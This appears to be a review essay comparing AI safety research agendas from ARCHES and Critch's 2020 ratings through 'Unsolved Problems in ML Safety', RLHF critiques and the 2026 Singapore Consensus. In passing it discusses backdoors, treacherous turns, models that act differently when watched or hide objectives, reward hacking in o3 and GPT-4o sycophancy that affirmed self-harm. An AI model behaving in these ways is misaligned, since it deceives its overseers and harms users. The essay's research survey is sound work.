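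Their central concept is prepotent AI, which meets two conditions once someone deploys it:

- It transforms the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of people can stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group agrees that they should.

Prepotence does not require superintelligence. A virus can kill a large animal without being smarter than it in any ordinary sense, because it only has to get past the immune system. Similarly, an AI system might become unstoppable just by copying itself too quickly for people to respond, persuading nations to give up control of their resources, or outperforming all human scientists and engineers.

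Critch and Krueger then argue that prepotent AI would probably be fatal unless people worked to prevent it from being so. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines already work under the sea and on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would therefore harm people more than machines, and nobody could reverse a change that turned out badly.

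The weak point of Critch and Krueger's argument is its comparison with an arbitrarily chosen system, because engineers choose systems deliberately and would normally try to avoid killing everyone. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, and they decline to estimate how much would be enough. Their argument gives a good reason to make that effort but little basis for estimating the probability of extinction.

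### One or many people, one or many systems

ARCHES treats the use of AI as delegation and sorts research by how many people delegate to how many systems. An organisation counts as one person if it is united enough to act like one.

| Case | Illustration | Research directions |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One user and one household robot | 12 |
| Single/multi | One company and its fleet of delivery robots | 8 |
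| Multi/single | Several governments sharing control of one system | 5 |
| Multi/multi | Rival firms' trading programs in one market | 4 |

Critch and Krueger expect any powerful single/single system to become part of a multi/multi situation soon after someone builds it. Outsiders will want a share of control, its makers will have reason to sell copies, and competitors will try to reproduce it. The result may be dangerous even if each system does what its owner wants. For example, interactions among competing firms' trading programs produced the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

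Their most extreme example is an economy of automated companies. People might first automate firms in finance or manufacturing for efficiency, then in mining and forestry, until the firms could supply each other and no longer needed human workers or customers. People would then have nothing to bargain with, and the firms' pollution or use of resources could make the Earth uninhabitable. The danger would come from many developers' systems together, so testing any one system's objective could miss it.

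People might also manage such problems without new technical work. In 1987, countries signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Critch and Krueger mention this success but think it wise to prepare in case coordination is harder next time. Their list still has three times as many single/single directions as multi/multi ones. They regard single/single work as a first step, since people who cannot direct one system are unlikely to manage many.

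### Weighing two directions

For each of its 29 research directions, ARCHES describes a scenario in which the work could reduce existential risk, then ways the work could increase that risk. The first direction is transparency and explainability, which covers tools for inspecting how a system works or explaining its decisions. These tools are necessary because networks fail in ways that people don't expect. In an experiment that Critch and Krueger cite, an image classifier mislabeled 68% of its test images when a single pixel in each was changed. Better tools could help developers discover before deployment that a system is prepotent or misaligned.

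The same tools could also help engineers build more complicated systems than they otherwise could. If the tools then stopped working on systems close to prepotence, developers would have reached dangerous capabilities sooner and lost their means of checking them. Training a system to give explanations that people find convincing carries another risk, because it teaches the system to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake.

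The second direction is calibrated confidence, in which a system's stated probabilities match how often it is right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence } p) = p.$$

When a calibrated AI system gives statements a probability of 90%, about 90% of them should be true. Developers could ask such a system how likely a new AI is to be safe, or make a powerful system stop and consult someone when its confidence is low.

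Calibration alone would not make deployment safe. If a perfectly calibrated system assigned each of 1,000 designs a 99% chance of being safe, about 10 would be dangerous, and a single prepotent system could cause extinction. Nobody could check the system's record on prepotent AI either, because there are no past cases. Critch and Krueger compare this to an investment adviser who promises a 99% chance of success but has no track record, so his client can only ask how he reached the number.

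They also list four side effects that any progress on single/single delegation might have. Competing developers may become more willing to deploy, people may lose skills by relying on machines, methods that work on weak systems may create false confidence about strong ones, and systems may spread before anyone understands how they interact. All four could apply to confidence reports, especially the first, since a company racing its competitors would want a reassuring number.

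This method exposes harms that researchers might otherwise overlook, but does not determine whether the benefits outweigh them. Critch and Krueger called it "highly rudimentary" and did not rank the research directions.

### Critch's ratings

Five months later, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) did rank established research areas, using three scores that Critch called "entirely subjective". Helpfulness measures the likely effect of new contributions on existential safety, including when people with other aims use them. Educational value measures how much a researcher worried about extinction would learn from the area. Neglect measures how far technical progress falls short of what he thought necessary.

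| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Place in the 2016 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 4 | 1 | An approach to scalable oversight |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | One of the five problems |
| Reinforcement learning with several agents | 2 | 6 | 4 | Not on the list |
| Theory of agents | 3 | 8 | 8 | Not on the list |
| Limiting side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | One of the five problems |
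| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | Not on the list |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | Set aside |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | Not on the list |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | Set aside, as transparency |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | Not on the list |

Critch's scores, which are out of 10, are low or middling for the research areas closest to the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Fairness and transparency, which Amodei and colleagues had set aside, score higher. Critch started from extinction risk but arrived at some of the same priorities as Raji and Dobbe, who started from present harms.

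Robustness scores 1 for helpfulness because companies need reliable products and will pay for the research anyway. Critch expected progress mainly to make deployment happen sooner. He thought companies would use preference learning to make products and advertisements that people click on. He extended the argument to alignment in general, saying that progress there would leave less time to negotiate treaties on the use of AI.

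Work on side effects scores 4 because it mostly concerns accidents that affect a system's own users. Critch was more worried about harm to outsiders, particularly when several interacting systems cause it and legal responsibility is hard to assign.

Critch's high scores depend on a theory of how technical work influences governments. A company can resist a rule by saying that nobody knows how to comply with it. That excuse is less plausible if the necessary method is one year away than if it is ten years away, and even less plausible if researchers have already published it. He therefore wanted computer scientists to anticipate what society would demand of AI and start work on solutions. Interpretability could also let rival countries inspect each other's systems, which would make treaties easier to agree on. Computational social choice, the study of algorithms for group decisions, could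 help people govern systems that act too quickly for human supervision.

The theory of agents illustrates the difference between his first two scores. Critch gives it the highest educational value on the list because it questions basic assumptions, but only 3 for helpfulness, because people could use a better understanding of decision-making to manipulate the public as well as to protect it. He also considered it the most neglected area in 2020. Critch gives a calculation to show how reliable basic operations must be. Suppose people hand some control to AI systems a million times, and each occasion is independently safe with probability $p$. To have even a 55% chance that nothing goes disastrously wrong,

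$$p^{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.55, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.9999994.$$

### Replies to the ratings

Paul Christiano, whose work on human preferences belongs to one of the lowest-rated areas, questioned Critch's account of deployment in a comment on the essay. Suppose a company releases a system once its scores for reliability and speed total 100. With a reliability of 60, it waits for a speed of 40. If research raises reliability to 70, the company can release at a speed of 30, so the product arrives sooner but is also more reliable. Critch replied in 2021 that reliability matters so much that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. In that case, the company releases at the same reliability with or without the research, which only changes the date.

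The later history of human feedback fits parts of both accounts. Human feedback helped turn language models into products that spread very quickly, as Critch feared, but it also made the models better at following instructions.

Christiano also defended alignment research directly, arguing that if developers can control what their systems try to do, fewer systems will competently pursue things nobody wants. He thought existing firms and governments could use aligned AI to manage many of the remaining problems. Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful assistant would not automatically make society healthier and could hasten a destructive outcome.

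Critch's claim that companies will solve the low-rated problems anyway drew mixed responses. Rohin Shah agreed that commercial incentives are strong, and estimated a 10% chance of an existentially bad alignment failure if people focused on the long term did no extra work. He still gave alignment more weight relative to governance than Critch did, because he was more optimistic about governance. Another commenter, Nisan, doubted that alignment was so easy that any product would be safe if it passed a company's internal review and caused no immediate lawsuits.

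Shah also objected that the low-rated areas produce methods the high-rated ones need. A government may demand that AI systems be fair, or that they not deceive people into thinking they are human. To comply, a company has to train the system to behave that way, using techniques from preference learning, and ensure that the behaviour persists in new conditions, which is a robustness problem. The objection is strong because Shah accepts Critch's theory of influence and disputes only the scores. Critch had already conceded part of the argument that such work builds skills, since he scored educational value separately, though he gave both areas only 4.

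Koen Holtman challenged the theory itself, arguing that a lack of technical methods may not be what is holding regulation back. He noted that companies that make medical equipment already have to document their development process, and regulators can audit the records and keep a product off the market. Governments could impose the same duties on AI developers without any new research. Daniel Filan added that some demands for accountability are unjust or ineffective, such as rules that protect established companies from competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands.

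Critch had said he made the ratings with essentially no deference to other researchers. A single rating can also hide a mix of large possible benefits and large possible harms, as Raymond Arnold, who comments as Raemon, noticed about the 3 given to the theory of agents. Christiano suspected that most of the disagreement came from Critch's unusual estimates of how big various risks are, and said arguments about those estimates would be more likely to change his mind.

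### How Critch's view changed

In 2016 Critch co-wrote an agenda about aligning systems with their operators. In June 2020 he and Krueger called alignment the "first and simplest prerequisite" for integrating highly intelligent AI into society, but by November he considered contributions to alignment research generally unhelpful for existential safety, apart from their educational value. He had also broadened his definition of existential safety to include outcomes morally comparable to extinction.

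The replies did not change his mind. In 2021 he wrote that the largest share of his estimated risk of existential failure came from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. Krueger has continued in a similar direction. In 2025 he co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government step by step, without any AI system suddenly seizing power.

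## The 2021 revision: Unsolved Problems in ML Safety

Critch wrote his 2020 ratings for readers who already worried about human extinction. Ten months later, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" addressed machine-learning researchers in general, many of whom did not share that concern. Hendrycks and colleagues presented their list as a revised and expanded version of the one in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Two of the new paper's four authors, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also worked on the earlier paper.

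"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" favoured problems that greater capability would probably make worse, or that would otherwise get harder during the 2020s. This rule leaves out faults that disappear as models improve, such as misreading untidy handwriting. Applying it requires a forecast, which can be wrong. For example, language models of the time repeated popular misconceptions more often as they grew larger, so this problem seemed to qualify, but the trend reversed once developers trained larger models with human feedback.

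### Robustness and monitoring

Robustness, the first of the list's four areas, covers rare events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car, for example, has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, but ignore one printed on a shirt. Each case is rare, but a fleet of cars will meet many of them. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed standard tests built from simulated rare events, including some that are difficult even for people. They also wanted tests for "competent errors", as when a digital assistant competently books a flight to the wrong city. Shah and colleagues later called a similar problem goal misgeneralisation.

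Most research on attacks used one simplified game. An attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to an image to make a classifier mislabel it, subject to

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

In the version with $p = \infty$, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and $\epsilon$ is 8, the attacker can change a pixel of 100 to any value from 92 to 108. Real attackers have no such limit. Someone trying to get a picture past a copyright filter can rotate it, and malware doesn't have to resemble any harmless program as long as the detector misses it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to test defences against visible changes and against attacks the defender had not seen before.

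Monitoring, the second area, starts with anomaly detectors, which warn operators about unfamiliar inputs or behaviour. A useful detector needs few false alarms as well as a high detection rate, because people who get too many false alarms stop responding. Suppose a company handles a million requests a day, 10 of them dangerous. If its detector catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, its staff will get 9 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. In 2021, detectors for large images could not even reliably flag random noise as unusual.

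Operators also have to know when to overrule a model, and calibrated probabilities help with this. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that models could state these probabilities in words and make them conditional, for example by saying that event A is 60% likely if event B happens and 25% likely if it doesn't. An operator who thinks B is 40% likely can then work out that A is $0.4 \times 60\% + 0.6 \times 25\% = 39\%$ likely.

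Honesty, by contrast, means that a model asserts only what it believes, even if the belief is false. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so one proposed test checks whether its answers contradict each other, on the assumption that a model cannot believe incompatible answers. That assumption may not always hold, because people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs and a model might too.

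The rest of monitoring involves searching for functions that a model's operators don't know about. Some are backdoors, which an attacker plants during training. For example, a face-recognition system at a building's entrance might work normally except that it lets in anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses. Others appear without anyone planting them. Larger versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could do arithmetic even though nobody had specifically trained them to.

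Hendrycks and colleagues urged large research groups to scan their models for dangerous abilities, using a growing collection of tests. They also suggested planting hidden functions in models to see whether detection methods find them. Some abilities might resist testing altogether. In one experiment they cite, simulated organisms evolved to detect when they were being monitored, played dead, and behaved differently afterwards.

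### Alignment and systemic safety

The third area, alignment, concerns the goals that systems pursue. Hendrycks and colleagues divide it into four difficulties.

| Difficulty | Example | A suggested direction |
|---|---|---|
| Goals are hard to specify | A website can measure clicks but not its users' wellbeing | Train models to predict what people find pleasant |
| Goals are hard to optimise | What feels good now can reduce wellbeing later | Put agents in moral dilemmas and record the trade-offs they make |
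| Proxies are brittle | The boat-racing agent scored well without finishing | Search learned reward functions for errors an agent could exploit |
| Proxies have unintended consequences | Engineers who modernised the world also sped up climate change | Build agents that prefer reversible actions |

The third row shows how the areas depend on each other. When one neural network scores another's behaviour, the second can raise its score by finding inputs that the first misjudges, which is also what an attacker looks for. Better defences against attackers could therefore make a learned reward harder to game.

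Another proposal, value clarification, was to build systems that can do moral philosophy, because a goal that seems right today may look wrong in thirty years as people's values change. As a first step, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested building a program that could do well in the philosophy olympiad, a contest for school students.

Early versions of the paper called the fourth area external safety, and the final version calls it systemic safety. Research in this area uses machine learning to reduce dangers that come from an AI system's surroundings. For example, an attacker who breaks into ordinary software can steal a well-designed model or take control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore wanted models that detect intruders and repair insecure code.

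"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also called for research to improve the decisions of political leaders. Nuclear weapons worked reliably throughout the Cold War, but misunderstandings between governments still led to several close calls. One direction was to train models to forecast political events, then test them on past events using only information from before each one. This test is difficult to run on a language model because the model's training text may describe what happened next.

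Systemic safety partly addresses Raji and Dobbe's call for researchers to look beyond the model, but it mainly covers what machine-learning researchers could build. A better forecasting tool, for example, would not have helped the engineers who warned against launching Challenger, because they already had a good forecast but no power to act on it.

### The case for working on all four

An appendix explains the division using a wet floor. A fan that dries the floor is systemic safety, and a warning sign is monitoring, because it keeps people away. Young adults are less likely than the elderly to be badly hurt in a fall, which corresponds to robustness. Alignment would make the floor less slippery to begin with. The same idea can be written as

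$$\text{risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{vulnerability},$$

so halving all three factors cuts the risk to an eighth.

Hendrycks and colleagues also compare the four areas to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. If four independent layers each let through 10% of hazards, only $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000, pass them all. A single layer would have to let through 1,000 times fewer hazards to match that.

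Independence is a strong assumption, though. If 1% of hazards can defeat every layer, perhaps because a capable model understands how all the defences work, then at least 1% will get through, however good the layers are against everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues call their picture highly simplified and describe the four areas as interdependent. The argument is a good reason to have several defences, but it can't be used to decide how much effort each deserves.

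"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" scored problems on importance, neglect and tractability. Cyber defence got top marks for both neglect and tractability. Value clarification was rated just as neglected but got the lowest mark for tractability. Resistance to attackers got the lowest mark for neglect because it was already among the ten most-studied topics at leading conferences.

### What happened to the five problems

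| Problem from 2016 | Place in the 2021 list |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Alignment, under unintended consequences |
| Reward hacking | Alignment, under brittle proxies |
| Scalable oversight | No heading; parts appear under monitoring and brittle proxies |
| Safe exploration | No heading; the closest advice is to teach systems to obey constraints and act cautiously |
| Distributional shift | Robustness to rare events, anomaly detection and calibration |

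The largest addition is attackers. Amodei and colleagues had set aside security and abuse because they defined accidents as unintended. Hendrycks and colleagues defined their subject as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and rare risks, and an attack can be either. They also hoped that systems built to withstand the worst attacks would cope better with extreme inputs that arise by chance. Emergent abilities were also new to the list, because the models that displayed them hardly existed in 2016.

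"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" dropped safe exploration partly on the expectation that reinforcement learning would change. In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that the field seemed ready for an upheaval like those in computer vision and language processing, and that safety methods designed for its current form might become obsolete. They were broadly right, since the rise of language models left little use for most of the exploration methods from 2016.

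The lack of a heading for scalable oversight looks like a worse omission, because the release of ChatGPT about a year later soon made the topic central to the field. Hendrycks and colleagues did mention systems that could verify statements that would take people too long to check.

### Recruitment as a strategy

The list's success would depend less on which problems turned out to matter than on having "a large and capable research community", its authors wrote. They reasoned that methods go out of date quickly. Someone who cared about AI safety in 2009 could hardly have invented a technique that still works on modern systems, but could have trained people who would be professors by now. In 2021 Hendrycks counted the safety papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and found they were about 2% of the total. He and Woodside wanted more than 30%.

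Hendrycks and colleagues give other reasons to start early. They cite an estimate that engineers make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development. Experts can also take years to find a mistake, as they did with Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which had passed peer review. And regulators can set stricter standards if the methods for meeting them already exist. Critch makes a similar argument about why technical work influences governments.

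Recruiting newcomers to safety research requires problems they will agree to work on. For most machine-learning researchers, that meant a clear task and a way to measure progress on it, although a measurable task may not be the one that matters for safety.

### The restatement for readers worried about extinction

In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside published a series of posts called "Pragmatic AI Safety", one of which restated the 2021 list and explained how each area relates to existential risk. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" did not fully discuss that risk because it was written for an academic audience.

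In 2021 the main example of a backdoor was the face-recognition system triggered by the glasses. In the restatement, detecting backdoors is practice for detecting a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until people can no longer stop it. Anomaly detectors, which had warned operators about faults and misuse, now also had to detect rogue AI early enough for someone to intervene.

Hendrycks and Woodside also added power-averseness, which means training systems not to acquire more power than a task needs. They said only a handful of people worked on it, and they recognised that an army, for example, would not want such a system unless its rivals accepted the same limits. Another addition, cooperative AI, uses ideas from game theory to help AI systems and people avoid destructive conflict. They rated this area as highly neglected, but a commenter pointed to an estimate of nearly 10,000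 papers on multi-agent learning in 2020 alone. Whether the rating is fair depends on how many of those papers are relevant to catastrophic risk.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also adopted a rule against capabilities externalities, meaning gains in general ability that safety research produces as a by-product. It therefore preferred honesty to truthfulness. A model becomes more truthful whenever it learns more facts, so work on truthfulness could easily turn into ordinary capabilities research. The paper recommended that researchers measure whether a safety method also made models more capable in general.

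One critic replied on a forum that the distinction would fail in practice. Companies hesitate to release a product that confidently states falsehoods, so a method that makes models honest is commercially valuable and speeds up deployment. The critic thought that avoiding all such work would mean giving up realistic safety methods for small delays. Hendrycks answered that commercial value is not the same as general capability, and that safer products speed up AI much less than direct work on capability does. Critch and Christiano had much the same disagreement over robustness. Hendrycks's answer is reasonable for methods that leave a model's abilities unchanged, such as recalibrating its probabilities, but human feedback made models both safer and far more useful, and it is hard to see how anyone could have had one effect without the other.

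### Candour and persuasion

Concern about catastrophe is visible in the 2021 paper's appendix, which gives the highest importance to problems whose solution would directly reduce the risk of "more plausible permanent catastrophes", but the appendix comes after the references. The short introduction that Hendrycks (2021) wrote for machine-learning readers, *Unsolved ML safety problems*, illustrates the problems with foggy roads and misclassified photographs and does not mention extinction.

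One defence of this approach is that the problems are worth solving for ordinary reasons. A better intrusion detector, for example, is useful in itself, so the people who build one have not been tricked into useless work. Amodei had argued before 2016 that safety research should make sense even to people who ignore the long term.

However, the omission means that readers who don't know why a problem is on the list can't dispute the reason, and they may choose the wrong version of the problem. If the purpose is to stop a powerful system from exploiting a learned reward, defences against unforeseen attacks matter much more than defences against tiny changes to photographs, but tiny changes were easier to measure and already popular.

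Hendrycks and Woodside also helped organise a 2022 competition that offered $20,000 for short arguments to persuade policymakers, technology managers and researchers that AI safety is important. One LessWrong reader complained that it rewarded arguments for being convincing rather than true and paid for only one side of the case, but accepted that it might be worth running anyway. The organisers replied that they would reject misleading entries and wanted arguments that were sound as well as effective.

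That answers only part of the complaint, because a sound argument can still leave out the best objection. Other readers suggested prizes for refutations, or testing whether people could explain the concern accurately after reading an entry. The site's moderators removed the announcement from the front page, which is meant for posts that explain rather than persuade. In August the organisers offered another $20,000, this time for explanations of safety concepts that the public could understand. *USD20k in Bounties for AI Safety Public Materials* (2022) argued that very few researchers or policymakers were thinking seriously about existential safety, and that more public discussion would make the subject easier to raise.

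The restatement is better than other problem lists on this point because Hendrycks and Woodside give criticisms of each area they recommend, including some criticisms they reject.

Hendrycks became more open about extinction risk over time, though not with every audience. In a 2023 workshop talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, he warned that AI weapons combined with other dangers "can get very existential". That May, a summary of the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute opened with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and again left out extinction. Two days later the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published a statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By then many machine-learning researchers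 were evidently willing to discuss extinction, although ChatGPT had come out since the 2021 paper and may have changed their minds more than any argument did.

### The list in 2026

Leading developers now routinely test their strongest models before release for hazardous capabilities, such as assisting with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and publish many of the results. The warning about organisms that played dead looks prescient, since developers now report models that show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Removing a dangerous ability has proved harder than finding one. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that a capability might be hidden rather than gone, and researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge with a little retraining.

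Researchers have also taken up the idea of planting hidden functions. In 2025 a group at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included tools for inspecting the model's internals. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside had given such tools their lowest mark for tractability, partly because nobody had managed to use them to find a function someone else had implanted.

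"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" was also too quick to doubt that proxy gaming was a research area in its own right. It described proxy gaming as a mixture of resistance to attackers, anomaly detection and the search for hidden functions. Some current remedies, such as monitors that watch for cheating, fit that description, but the reward hacking that METR found in o3 has made the problem a subject of its own.

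In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues called the danger of automated hacking "speculative", but it no longer is. They recommended clearly defensive techniques, and Hendrycks and Woodside specifically favoured detectors over programs that practise breaking in. But the models that now find flaws in software are general-purpose, and they help attackers as well as defenders. AI systems also now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, but it is much less clear that this helps political leaders make better decisions in a crisis.

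The more philosophical parts of the alignment section have had the least influence on practice. Developers have not made models of human wellbeing the standard objective for recommender systems, and automated moral philosophy remains a small research area. Companies have instead mostly written rules and principles in ordinary language and trained their models to follow them, a simpler approach that appears as one item in the 2023 summary.

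## Problem lists for language models, 2023 to 2026

The 2016 list used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate its problems. After ChatGPT's release, researchers could write lists about products that millions of people used. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) covers only the training method that had turned language models into chatbots.

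### Faults that better practice can fix

This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper and colleagues find 23 problems in its three steps and label each one tractable or fundamental. The reward model in the table is the network trained to predict people's judgements.

| Step | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting human judgements | 6 | 4 |
| Training the reward model | 1 | 4 |
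| Training the language model | 4 | 2 |
| Training both networks together | 2 | 0 |

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2023) calls a problem fundamental if solving it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. It calls the other problems tractable, though they can still be very hard.

The difference is clearest in two cases where people approved bad work. In one experiment, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object without grasping it, because this looked like a grasp from that angle. Casper and colleagues label this kind of problem tractable, since developers can show people everything the system can observe. A second camera angle might be enough here, without changing the three steps.

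In the other case, people checked summaries that a model had written and missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. No equivalent of a second camera would help here, because the checkers already had the information they needed and were limited by their own ability. Casper and colleagues expect this limit to matter more as models become more capable than people. They call the problem fundamental because solving it would mean no longer relying on human judgement in the way RLHF does.

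The line between tractable and fundamental problems is blurry. The summary experiment came from research on models that write critiques to help people find mistakes. If a person reads a critique and then picks the better of two summaries, all three steps of RLHF are still there, but a machine has done part of the judging. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is soft. They label weakness against attackers tractable, although attempts to guarantee resistance to realistic attacks have failed so far. They label the inability of one reward function to represent a diverse society fundamental, but grant that this problem limits alignment in general, so replacing RLHF would not remove it.

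Another fundamental problem comes from the arithmetic of comparisons. Suppose people always value answers of type A at 1. They value answers of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook the merits of B in the other 60% and value it at 0. People will then prefer A 60% of the time, although B averages 4. Under the formula that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, the reward model fits these choices with

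$$\hat{r}(A) - \hat{r}(B) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41,$$

so training pushes the language model towards A. Asking for scores would reveal how much people like B at its best, but scoring takes more effort than comparing, and different people use a scale differently. Casper and colleagues count this trade-off between rich and cheap feedback as unavoidable.

The labels are meant to guide developers, who can work on tractable problems by choosing raters more carefully or checking their work. For fundamental problems, Casper and colleagues recommend either avoiding RLHF or adding other safeguards. But one failure can fall under both labels. They list sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, under both raters' biases (tractable) and people's tendency to be misled (fundamental). In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to catch how sycophantic its GPT-4o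 model had become, and the model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. Better raters might have helped, but people generally like to hear that they are right.

### Eighteen challenges and more than 200 questions

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) covers language models as a whole. Its 42 authors include David Krueger, who had co-written ARCHES with Critch, and Casper. The paper is mainly for junior researchers, and each of its questions is meant to be about big enough for a graduate thesis.

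| Group | Challenges | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | 7 | It is hard to estimate what a model can do; agents that are safe alone may be unsafe together |
| Development and deployment methods | 6 | Further training does not assure safety; tools for explaining a model's behaviour are missing or unreliable |
| Sociotechnical challenges | 5 | It is unclear which values to build in; governance is lacking |

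The first group differs most from the 2016 list. Amodei and colleagues mostly asked how to make a system behave when its designer roughly knew what it could do. Seven of the 18 challenges are now about what language models can do and how they do it. One concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Anwar and colleagues ask, among other things, whether this happens because the model has learned to run its own optimisation process, which Hubinger and colleagues called mesa-optimisation.

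The challenge on evaluation gives a sense of the detail. Anwar and colleagues argue that tests of language models are confounded and biased, and divide the problem into seven parts:

- Small changes to the wording of a prompt can change the result.
- Test questions may have been in the training data.
- A developer may have trained the model specifically for the test.
- A language model that grades answers has biases.
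- So do the people who grade them for pay, and they make mistakes.
- The evaluation as a whole can be systematically biased.
- The work may be too hard for anyone to grade.

Take the second part, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 200 of them were in the training data. A model gets 95% of those right, and 60% of the other 800. Its score is

$$\frac{190 + 480}{1000} = 67\%,$$

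although it can answer only 60% of questions it has not seen. A rival that had seen none of the questions and scored 64% would be the better model but would rank lower. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data to find the 200 questions, and searching for exact copies would miss translations and paraphrases. A student could spend a whole thesis on detecting contamination from a model's answers alone, and that is only one part of one challenge.

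The last of the seven parts is scalable oversight. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed it as one of five problems in 2016, and by 2024 it was a subheading under one of 18 challenges. The list has grown, but the problem is no smaller, because a grader who can't judge a model's answers can't train or test the model.

Anwar and colleagues say they chose challenges that are foundational, meaning that assuring safety would be highly difficult without overcoming them. They gave priority to challenges that are not speculative, are ready for research and bear on current or forthcoming models. Within the list, they advise readers to pick the sections that match their interests. The order in which questions are studied matters a good deal, because 200 questions would take 800 years of work if each took a student four years.

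"Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" also uses broader definitions than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did in 2016. A system is aligned if it is trying to do what its developer intends, and safe if it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm. An aligned model can therefore be unsafe, for instance because it is not able to do what it is trying to do. The definition of safety comes from Nancy Leveson, the engineer whose lessons Dobbe applies to AI. It leaves out deliberate harm, although one of the paper's 18 challenges is the malicious use of language models.

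### A list that rivals could accept

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a conference that Singapore convened on 26 April 2025. The more than 100 participants came from 11 countries and included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and staff of several governments' AI safety institutes. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-authored both the 2016 and the 2021 lists, also attended.

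A planning committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Lan Xue, wrote a consultation draft drawing on the International AI Safety Report and 13 other sets of priorities, among them the list by Anwar and colleagues and the agendas of leading AI companies. Every participant received the draft, which then went through several rounds of written and in-person comments with the aim of keeping the points that had broad support. Participants, including those from companies such as OpenAI, spoke for themselves and not for their employers.

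The result divides technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment covers the severity and likelihood of harm. Development covers building a trustworthy system, which includes specifying what it should do and verifying that it does so. Control covers monitoring a system after deployment and intervening when necessary. The boundaries depend on what counts as the system. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to development if it is part of the system, and to control if it is added from outside.

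Much of this vocabulary goes back to the document that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote for the 2015 open letter. They separated verification from validity, and *The Singapore Consensus* keeps the distinction as the questions "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?"

Negotiation introduced the idea of areas of mutual interest, which earlier lists had not needed. These are topics where competitors lose little by sharing results, such as thresholds for unacceptable risk. Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety in a similar way. The idea makes cooperation easier to defend inside a company or a government, but it doesn't indicate how important a topic is, and some of the most important safety results may be ones that a company would rather keep to itself.

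The text excludes AI policy and calls technical solutions necessary but not sufficient. It defines a system in almost the same way as the International AI Safety Report, so Dobbe's criticism that the report's definition leaves out people applies here too.

### The 2026 edition

The second conference took place in May 2026, and the new edition followed in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included employees of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The chapter on development opens with Weld and Etzioni's 1994 warning that society will reject autonomous agents unless there is a credible way to make them safe.

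Societal resilience, which had been a subsection of control in 2025, became a fourth area. The contributors made the change because they saw misuse and malfunctions growing despite efforts to prevent them. For a threat such as an engineered pathogen, work in the other three areas focuses on the model. Researchers in risk assessment measure how much it helps a novice, developers can filter dangerous material out of its training data, and a monitor can block suspicious requests. Societal resilience adds measures outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker whichever model the attacker used.

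The first of the new priorities is misuse, which the 2016 list set aside. According to the 2026 edition, new models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and several developers can no longer rule out a high risk that their models could help someone make a biological weapon.

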